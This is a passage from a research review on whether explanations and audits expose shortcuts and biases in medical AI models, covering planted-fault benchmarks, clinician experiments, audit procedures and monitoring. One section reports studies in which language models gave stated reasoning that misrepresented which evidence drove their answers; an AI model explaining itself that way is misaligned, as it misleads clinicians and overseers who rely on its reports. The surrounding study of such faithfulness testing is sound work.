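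To score the methods, the researchers took images in which the signal changed the prediction and measured what share of the signal's pixels fell in the top 10% of the map. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.75. They also compared each image's maps with and without the signal, which should differ if the model relies on it. Attri-Net did best overall. Among the post hoc methods, SHAP, which works with patches of an image rather than single pixels, found the tag very well but struggled with the thin lines. Only Attri-Net showed the lines recognisably. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model used the signal, which fits the high false-alarm figures in the earlier study.

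These results are more encouraging than those of Adebayo's team, partly because Adebayo's team tested neither SHAP nor an interpretable classifier. But both measures that Sun and colleagues used depend on knowing the signal, because one counts its pixels and the other requires adding it to an image. So their experiment shows which methods can confirm a suspicion, and they call for tests with people.

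A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to finding an unsuspected fault. The researchers added a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1" to the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The model produces a single summary picture for each disease, and the tag was legible in the one for enlarged hearts. An engineer could have noticed it there without choosing a tagged X-ray or suspecting that tags were a problem. The text also appeared faintly in the summary for fluid in the lungs, probably because the two conditions often occur together. It disappeared when the researchers retrained the model with guidance to avoid the tag. This is an advantage of building a model to be interpretable, at least when the shortcut is text, which is about the easiest kind to recognise. A summary picture would be much less helpful if the shortcut were a slight blur.

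Researchers can also test heat maps without planting a fault, by measuring how closely they match radiologists' outlines of disease, as Arun and colleagues did in 2021. But a poor match may mean either that the map misrepresents the model or that it correctly shows the model relied on something else, such as a tag. An auditor would want a map to reveal such reliance, but this test would score the map lower for doing so. A good match doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a chest drain can overlap the disease. Such benchmarks are useful for judging whether a map can help a doctor locate an abnormality, but they can't replace planted faults as a test of whether explanations reveal shortcuts.

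### Searching a whole dataset

The newest methods look for patterns across many images instead of having a person inspect heat maps one at a time. One of them, OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, compares heat maps from three networks. It uses each region's median rank across all the test images, so one unusual map has little effect on the result.

In this experiment, the planted fault is a skewed training set. Of the 5,000 women in the chest X-ray training data, 4,975 had fluid around the lungs, compared with 25 of the 5,000 men. OSCAR's shortcut score is the partial correlation between the suspect network's ranking and that of a network trained to predict sex. The score was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions to the pattern.

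OSCAR also helps determine whether a network uses the information it contains, a question left open by the work on race in X-rays. In the first type of network, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal activity almost as well after balanced training (AUROC 0.91) as after skewed training (0.92). OSCAR's correlation distinguished between the two training conditions.

Locating the shortcut didn't reliably lead to a repair. The researchers reduced the network's response to the suspicious regions and increased its response to the relevant ones, then measured accuracy for the combination of sex and diagnosis it handled worst. For chest X-rays, this accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in the other. In a separate task, recognising hair colour in photographs of faces, the equivalent figure rose from 21% to 75% for one network. The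 method probably did less for X-rays because signs of sex are spread over much of the image, for instance in the shadow of breast tissue, so there is no small region to suppress.

In August 2026, Achara and colleagues extended the method to shortcuts that affect only some of the images. For each image they make one map of the regions associated with the shortcut and one of the regions associated with the disease. They then break down the maps into eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups, and calculate how much of each pattern an image contains. Half of the test images serve to estimate each pattern's error rate. An image in the other half gets the risk score

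risk(x) = Σ (share of pattern k in x) × (error rate of pattern k).

An X-ray that is 70% a pattern with a 50% error rate and 30% a pattern with a 10% error rate has a risk of 0.38. For one chest X-ray network, the riskiest fifth of the images contained 57% of the errors. That network was wrong about 20% of the time, so an auditor who checked the riskiest 100 of the 500 images would see about 58 errors, compared with an expected 20 in a random 100. For the other types of network and medical image, the riskiest fifth contained between 31% and 46% of the errors.

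Random choice is easy to beat. An auditor who knew the training data linked fluid to sex could examine men with fluid and women without it, where a network using this shortcut should make most of its mistakes. The selection was also fairly unstable. When the researchers retrained the networks, only 26% to 53% of the selected images were the same. The groups may be more useful for showing where in the image a problem lies than for detecting it in the first place.

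Both methods require someone to name a recorded attribute, such as sex or scanner type. A hospital could test every variable in its records, training more networks for each one, but it would still miss a shortcut based on an attribute nobody had recorded. The 2026 paper suggests first using other software to find groups of images that the model often gets wrong, then testing whatever those images have in common.

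Some methods don't require a named attribute. An older one clusters heat maps for a person to inspect, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that it can expose shortcuts. For written reports, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that found a classifier wrongly associating the phrase "chest examination" with healthy patients, a fault nobody had planted. Adding the phrase to every report lowered the share of abnormal reports that the classifier caught by 2.2%, so the shortcut was real but small. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's explanation tools found widespread shortcuts in models trained without labels. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the work, one of these models, CLIP, gives too much weight to text and faces in pictures. Explanations can therefore reveal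 faults that nobody planted, at least to researchers looking for them, but planted faults are still needed because these successes don't show how many other faults the same tools missed.

### How realistic the planted faults are

A planted tag closely resembles the metal token in Zech's X-rays, but it is usually a stronger and simpler signal than real shortcuts. As a rough comparison, the Heidelberg mole classifier called 84% of harmless moles harmless without ink and 46% with ink, so the ink must have changed at least 38 of every 84 correct answers, or 45%. That corresponds to a spurious score of about 0.45 for harmless moles. Adebayo's team would have excluded this classifier from their experiment because its score was too low to count as faulty and too high to count as normal. Explanations would probably be less likely to expose a shortcut the model only partly relies on than a dominant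 one, since more of the map would highlight real signs of disease.

Real shortcuts are also less confined to one part of the image. Zech's network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image, so a heat map that correctly highlighted the token would have shown only part of the problem, and cropping out the token wouldn't have fixed it. The signs of race that Gichoya's team looked for remained detectable after heavy filtering of the image. The blur is the most realistic of the planted signals in this respect, and the explanations were worst at revealing it. Automatic concept discovery, in which software divides images into candidate concepts, has a similar weakness. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

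These differences matter more when a method succeeds than when it fails. A method that misses a crude fault that determines nearly every prediction will probably miss subtler ones too, but finding a bright tag is little evidence that a method would detect reliance on a scanner's contrast settings. The main exception is that engineers now know to look for tags, so an experienced auditor may first check for a signal that the experiments treat as unknown.

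Planted signals also represent only one kind of fault. A chest drain has a real connection to the disease, so even when a map correctly shows that the model uses the drain, a doctor has to decide whether it should. Faults caused by proxy labels resemble planted signals even less. A flawless explanation of the care-management score would have listed past diagnoses and medical costs, which look like sensible reasons to offer a patient extra care.

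## Experiments on whether people catch errors when shown explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation reveals a fault only if somebody looks at it and notices something wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a model's outputs, some wrong, with or without an explanation. The results are easy to misread because studies measure three different things. Trust is what people say about a model, like the ratings 200 people gave Adebayo's dog-breed models. Agreement is how often people adopt the model's output. Error detection is how often they reject wrong outputs without also rejecting more of the right ones. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy, even if they catch no more of its errors.

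### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

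Without any advice, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. With advice, their accuracy was as follows.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps restored about a fifth of that loss. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which rules out a full recovery, but the maps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or restored almost two thirds of the loss. Most of the loss without heat maps came from clinicians accepting diagnoses that the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist, and the maps did little to prevent this.

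Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps did highlight irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these maps obvious and expected people to stop relying on the model. But a clinician has to know that a bright patch over a rib means the model is using the rib, and that it shouldn't be. Some clinicians may not have known this, and some may have distrusted the map but still let the predicted number influence them. The accuracy figures can't show which of these happened.

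Other experiments show that wrong advice can strongly influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

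A hospital could withhold doubtful AI advice instead of explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians treating simulated cases of respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made their treatment decisions worse. When the researchers hid those predictions, the clinicians' accuracy was 55%, still below the 62% they reached without AI, although that gap could be due to chance. Hiding the predictions also led to more false negatives. In practice, the software would have to identify which of its predictions were unreliable, and a model that relies on a shortcut may assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

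### Where explanations helped

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that heat maps made people more accurate at inspecting images. They asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to find lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from a model, and a random half also saw a heat map. The maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on normal and on abnormal images, from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists (95% interval for the radiologists' gain, 1.1 to 8.3 points).

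Separating the model's right outputs from its wrong ones shows that the maps had different effects in the two groups.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Difference | 79.9 | 95.5 | 30.1 | 32.9 |

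The factory workers became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, while the radiologists mostly became more willing to agree with the model. The model's accuracy figures imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so a radiologist with a heat map accepted about four more correct outputs, on average, than one without, and overruled about 0.3 fewer wrong ones. With only five wrong outputs, the fall in overruling could easily be chance, and the paper reports no test of it. But the radiologists' gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct outputs, so it is not evidence that heat maps help people catch errors.

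The factory task may have been easier to check because its maps highlighted deviations from a faultless board. A worker could look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component was missing, whereas a faint shadow on a lung is harder to verify.

Written explanations raise the same problem of interpretation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan. Some worked alone, and others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who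 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

However, GPT-4 itself was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't. That one extra correct answer could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

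Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made GPT-4's good advice more convincing to radiologists, with no clear effect on whether they detected bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time without it. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's mistakes, which is true in comparison with the list of five suggestions. When the first suggestion on that list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases.

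In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with ordinary AI. Eye-tracking showed more fixations when a dermatologist disagreed with the system, so disagreement may prompt a closer look. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

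The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Of ten studies on clinicians' attitudes, four found that explanations increased trust and three found that they reduced it. Some of the reductions were appropriate because the advice being explained was wrong.

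### A transparent model that overpriced apartments

Heat maps are post hoc explanations, so their failures aren't evidence against Rudin's proposal to use readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested readable models in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two variables or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

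People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people with an eight-variable black box did. The researchers then showed everyone an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which used lower prices (both figures are converted from the published test statistics). This effect is fairly small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if transparency helped people notice mistakes.

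The researchers suggested two reasons. One was information overload, since people busy with a table of weights may not notice the odd number of bathrooms. The other was that people had first guessed the model's prediction, and those who understood the model had guessed too high a price and then kept their own estimates close to it. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference.

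The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and showed half the participants a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, by about 0.36 standard deviations. With it, the difference was no longer significant. This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because the message also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, which could have changed the minds of those who had noticed the third bathroom but thought the weights justified the price.

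A general warning that the AI can make mistakes may help much less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who saw it made errors 32% of the time if the researchers had warned them and 35% if they hadn't. People working without the AI got only 4% of the same images wrong. Software that flags unusual cases therefore looks more promising, and it works with opaque models too. But it would miss many shortcuts, since a tag on an X-ray isn't unusual in a hospital that tags every X-ray.

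Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their trick apartments by reading the model's weights, from which they could tell that extra bathrooms would make its predictions wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped the researchers find a fault but slightly hindered participants trying to price an apartment. A doctor on a ward is usually making a decision, like the participants, rather than looking for faults in the model.

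### Data scientists looking for faults

Developers can miss many errors even when shown explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, along with charts explaining it. The researchers had built in six common problems. Ten participants saw that data from 1994 might be out of date, but only four questioned a spike in predicted income at age 38, which came from filling in missing ages with the average. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one of the 11 noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

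Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important variables appeared as the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral.

Half of the participants had a generalised additive model, the readable kind that Caruana's team used for pneumonia, and the others had SHAP charts of a more complex model. The first group read their charts more accurately and with less effort, and were more sceptical of a model with scrambled charts. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, at least for people whose job is to examine models. Every participant had an explanation tool, so the study can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding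 faults.

Another approach is to show developers groups of similar errors and let them work out what the errors have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two programs that find such groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 pictures and described where they thought an object detector did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected new pictures that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

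With a random selection of errors, 35% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% and 73% for the two programs. Only the second program did significantly better than the random selection. Three students saw each set, and all three agreed on a description for only a quarter of the sets.

A description that fitted most of the pictures was no more likely to be correct. Suppose a detector finds 70% of stop signs, both in snow and overall. It misses 300 signs in 1,000 snowy pictures, and a program that collects errors can show a developer 20 of them. The developer sees snow in every picture and concludes that snow is the problem, although the detector does just as well in snow as elsewhere. Testing the idea on new snowy pictures would reveal the mistake before the company spent money on the wrong repair.

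### Drivers and safety operators

None of these experiments involved driving, and they are a poor guide to whether displaying what a car has detected would help someone take over in time. Senoner's radiologists typically spent about ten seconds on each X-ray, whereas Uber's car in Tempe first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. A screen showing the car's label for her switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object" might have alerted an operator who was watching it, but it could also have drawn the operator's eyes away from the road. It would not have helped an operator who was looking at a phone. Asking a person directly doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

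A useful experiment would plant perception errors and measure how many drivers noticed them, how long before a collision they took over, and how often they took over unnecessarily. This would be too dangerous on public roads, so it has to be done in simulators or on test tracks, where participants aren't at risk of dying and probably expect something to go wrong. Drivers' opinions of a display would be an unreliable measure, since a driver who finds it reassuring may watch the road less.

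### From an hour to months of use

Most people in these studies made their decisions in a single short session, and it's hard to say which way months of use would change the results. Errors were common in the experiments. In Dratsch's study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in Jabbour's, half of the predictions came from a biased model. On a ward where the model is wrong for one patient in 200, staff may stop checking. They are also busier than volunteers answering a survey, and spending ten seconds on each patient's heat map adds up to almost an hour and a half over 500 patients.

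Relying on a model may also change people's own judgement. The cell-sorting experiment had a second phase without the AI. In that phase, people who had used the AI without a warning got 24% of the previously misleading images wrong, while those who had been warned got 15% wrong and those who had never used it got 6% wrong. A doctor who has adopted a model's mistake in this way is less likely to notice it later.

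But longer use also gives people more evidence. Walter Huang drove past the same barrier repeatedly, which is how he noticed that his Tesla kept steering towards it. A doctor is unlikely to spot a pattern in three biased predictions, but after 50 she may realise that the model suspects pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80. In the selective prediction study, withholding predictions raised false negatives among clinicians new to AI but not among those with experience of it. This suggests that people adapt, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

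Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a hospital that wants to know whether its model is failing, because the hospital needs only one person to recognise and report the fault. If each of 200 clinicians independently has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 98%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is only 18%. An explanation could move clinicians from one of these rates to the other while barely changing their average accuracy, and an experiment would have to count reports of a faulty model to detect this.

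## Audit procedures and disclosure rules for medical models

A hospital can assign someone to look for faults in a model before it goes into use and at regular intervals afterward, instead of waiting for a clinician to become suspicious of it.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out an audit procedure that borrows from failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which people list what could go wrong with a process and rank the dangers in advance.

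Auditors need test cases with known diagnoses, the model's outputs for them, and details such as the patient's age and the scanner used. They rarely get the model's code and weights, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the same benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. Liu and colleagues also consider the training data a low priority, because a model's errors on those data are often only weakly related to its errors in use.

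Suppose a hospital wants to audit a program that sorts wrist X-rays from its emergency department so that radiologists read the likely fractures first. The auditor starts by defining the scope, which covers the patients the program is for (adults with a recent injury), what it should achieve (shorter waits for people with fractures), and what must never happen (a patient going home because nobody read a low-ranked X-ray).

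She then maps the possible failures, scores each from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency, and multiplies the two scores. A fracture that waits hours at the bottom of the queue might get 3 for each, which gives 9. Mistaking an old, healed fracture for a new one might get 1 for severity and 4 for frequency, which gives 4. The products are only for deciding what to investigate first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety. Auditors can add a score for how easily staff would notice the failure. In a real audit of a hip-fracture model, the auditors left this score out because staff couldn't easily have noticed most of the failures.

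Next, the auditor collects all 2,000 X-rays from one year, 300 of which show a fracture. The program flagged 270 of the fractures. She checks the groups already in the records, such as age and sex, and finds nothing unusual. Then she looks at the 30 missed fractures one by one and notices that 12 of the wrists contain a metal plate from an earlier operation. Nobody had recorded plates, so she goes through all 300 fractures and marks which wrists have one.

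| Fractures | Number | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a metal plate | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Without a plate | 276 | 18 | 93% |
| All | 300 | 30 | 90% |

With only 24 cases, the 95% interval for the first row runs from about 31% to 69%. She also found this group by looking at the errors, and anyone who examines enough groups will find one on which the model did badly by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend confirming such a result in a larger sample. Testing the model on another 100 fractures with plates would measure the sensitivity to within about ten percentage points.

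To find out whether the plate itself is the problem, she can edit a plate into 100 X-rays of fractures that the program caught. If the program now misses 40 of them, the plate is very likely the cause. If it still catches nearly all of them, the cause may be something that tends to go with plates, such as weaker bone.

The last step is to decide what to do about the failure. The vendor could retrain the program on more wrists with plates. The hospital can't, but the technician taking the X-ray can see the plate and send the image to the ordinary queue. The hospital should also tell the vendor what it found and set a date for the next audit.

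The hip-fracture audit was similar. The model was wrong in 2.5% of all cases, but the auditors noticed many abnormal bones and joints among its errors. They labelled every case with these abnormalities and found that the model was wrong in 50% of them. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a repost of an editorial, adds that the model's sensitivity had dropped at the threshold chosen in advance.

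This audit examined one model before hospitals used it. It showed that the procedure can find a serious fault, but it did not measure how much sooner hospitals discover failures when they audit their models. The procedure is best suited to finding shortcuts and poor performance in particular subgroups. It would catch a proxy label, such as medical costs in the American care-management score, only if the auditor compared the outputs with what the hospital wants to know.

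### Altering skin images until the decision flips

Reviewing errors works only if a person can see what the errors have in common. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a generative network to make such features visible. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that look like it.

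For each classifier, they trained a generator G to redraw an image so that the classifier would give it a chosen score. If f(x) is the classifier's score for image x, and c is the target, training pushes G towards three goals:

- f(G(x, c)) ≈ c, so the new image gets the target score.
- G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x, so redrawing the new image with the original score as the target roughly restores the original.
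- A second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, can't do so.

The second goal discourages needless changes, and the third prevents the generator from changing the classifier's output with meaningless specks. The generator produced two versions of each original, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists removed the images with visible defects, then viewed the remaining pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words. The main analysis used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, with one pair per image for each of the five classifiers.

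All five models responded to how dark the mark was, and nearly always treated a darker one as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. They differed much more in other respects.

| Classifier | What it is | Some of the features that influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known academic model | Irregular pigment networks; a pinker image looked more benign |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version has European approval | In dermatoscope images, a darker mark looked more benign |
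| Scanoma | Phone app | Irregular pigment networks; a pinker image looked more malignant, and grooved skin more benign |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Irregular pigment networks, white spots, visible pores |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of a contest winner | A blue-white veil; darker surrounding skin looked more malignant |

ModelDerm's reversal probably comes from changed conditions, since its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. The pink tint is more worrying because it can come from a lamp or a camera setting. To confirm the tint's effect, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real images. DeepDerm's and Scanoma's scores moved in opposite directions, as the generated images had suggested. The researchers couldn't test most other features this way because no reliable method exists for adding, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything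 else.

In ordinary photographs, all five classifiers were more likely to predict malignancy when the surrounding skin was darker. The effect was strongest in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The researchers couldn't tell whether the generators had imitated darker skin, poor lighting or a camera setting. The finding is a strong reason to test the classifiers on patients with darker skin, but it doesn't fully explain the effect.

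This audit found faults that nobody had named in advance, an advantage over the searches that require a recorded attribute. But it needs much more access than the procedure of Liu's team, because training the generator requires the classifier's weights. DeGrave and colleagues extracted these from the two apps' installation files, but the developers of some other prominent models refused to share theirs. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. The dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe, and how often they mentioned a feature does not reliably show how many diagnoses it changed.

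Researchers have since built similar tools for other kinds of images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents one for slides of cancer tissue. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish the generated images from real ones.

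### Removing leaking words from hospital notes

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) describes using explanations to repair a language model as well as to examine it. The model used notes on 1,956 planned spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. The patient did so in 438 cases. If a surgeon's note says "likely home tomorrow", a model can score well by repeating the surgeon's prediction.

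The researchers trained the model and used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to its predictions. If such a word was also on their list of discharge-related terms, they replaced it with a blank in the training notes. They then retrained the model, leaving the test notes unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges caught | 68% | 57% |
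| Share of positive predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The repaired model missed more discharges but gave more realistic probabilities. Cho and colleagues consider this a good trade, and it may be, but they acknowledge that they didn't try blanking out random words. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether removing these particular words caused the improvement.

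SHAP was also unlikely to reveal an unsuspected leak, because the researchers blanked out a word only if it was on their own list. They could have removed the whole list without SHAP. The way they selected notes may have left another leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery, but their rule for longer stays would also allow notes from later days. Any note from the third day that reached the model would show that the patient had not gone home the day after surgery. Elsewhere, the paper describes the inputs as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid this problem.

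Dropping the notes might have been a simpler fix. Logistic regression on procedure codes, demographics and other structured data had an AUROC of 0.91, and a model built from decision trees reached 0.95. But this fix would work only if the codes were in the record before the prediction, and hospitals often finalise billing codes later.

### Stated reasons and internal features

A language model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may misstate what influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They used a second language model to change one fact in a question at a time, measured which changes affected the answers, and compared these with the facts that the explanations presented as important. For example, if changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" altered the diagnosis in 30 of 100 cases, but the explanations mentioned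 smoking in only five, a reader of the explanations would underestimate how much smoking affected the diagnosis.

The researchers found cases in which the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. The models they tested are now old, and exam questions are much tidier than patient records, so the result doesn't show how often current models give misleading explanations in hospitals. But the test requires only the ability to run the model, so a hospital could repeat it on its own cases, which would be a much stronger check than just reading the model's stated reasons.

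Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, tries to avoid relying on the model's own account. In one common technique, activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two versions of an input, such as an X-ray with a metal plate and the same X-ray without it. She copies the activity of one internal component, k, from the first run into the second and measures

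effect of k = output with k copied − output without copying.

A large effect suggests that k carries information about the plate. But the result can depend on which pair of images she chose and how she measured the output. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network, and a third that found both were partly right. Lan and colleagues argue that, without agreed standards for checking such work, people in fields such as medicine can't make much use of it. The test also requires the model's weights, so a hospital can't apply it to a product whose vendor keeps them secret.

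### Monitoring after release

An audit describes a model at one moment, so the hospital also needs to track its inputs, its outputs and the patients' outcomes. For the wrist program, it might watch which machines the X-rays come from. A common measure of change is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If a new machine's share of the images rises from 10% to 40%, the index is 0.3 × 1.39 + 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.54. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change. The hospital can calculate this on the same day, without any diagnoses, but the program may still work well on the new machine's images. A change in the program's outputs is ambiguous too, because it might flag more wrists than usual due to a fault or because icy pavements have caused more falls.

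Only outcomes can show that the program is failing. Liu and colleagues suggest a "hard stop", a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the model. Suppose the hospital sees 25 wrist fractures a month and will switch the program off if it catches fewer than 20. If the program's true sensitivity falls to 70%, the chance of a stop is 81% each month. But if sensitivity stays at 90%, the chance of a needless stop is 3% a month, or about one in three over a year. A smaller hospital would have to accept more false alarms or wait longer to detect a real failure.

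When an alarm indicates that a hospital's program has missed too many fractures, the hospital still doesn't know why. A new X-ray machine, a software update or an increase in patients with metal plates could each lower the share of fractures the program detects. So could a change in what radiologists record as a fracture, in which case the program may be fine. To narrow down the cause, the hospital could run a fixed set of old X-rays through the program again. If the scores have changed, someone has changed the software or its settings. If they haven't, the cause probably lies in the new images, the patients or the recorded diagnoses. The hospital can only run this test if it has stored the old X-rays, their original scores and the program's version number.

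The wrist program is relatively easy to monitor because radiologists still read every X-ray and can record the fractures it misses. If they stopped reading the X-rays that the program ranks low, the hospital would lose this check.

Records of human review are useful to outsiders too. In WISeR, a pilot that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas. The figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software hadn't. A cautious program might refer every doubtful request to clinicians, so the gap isn't necessarily a failure. It could also come from a badly trained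 model, or from documents that only the reviewers saw. The government didn't announce that it had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included apparently inaccurate denials.

### The American disclosure rule

Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's purpose, who paid for it, the data behind it, its known risks, how well it performs, and the plan for monitoring it. Vendors must also manage the tools' risks. The software covered by the rule supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

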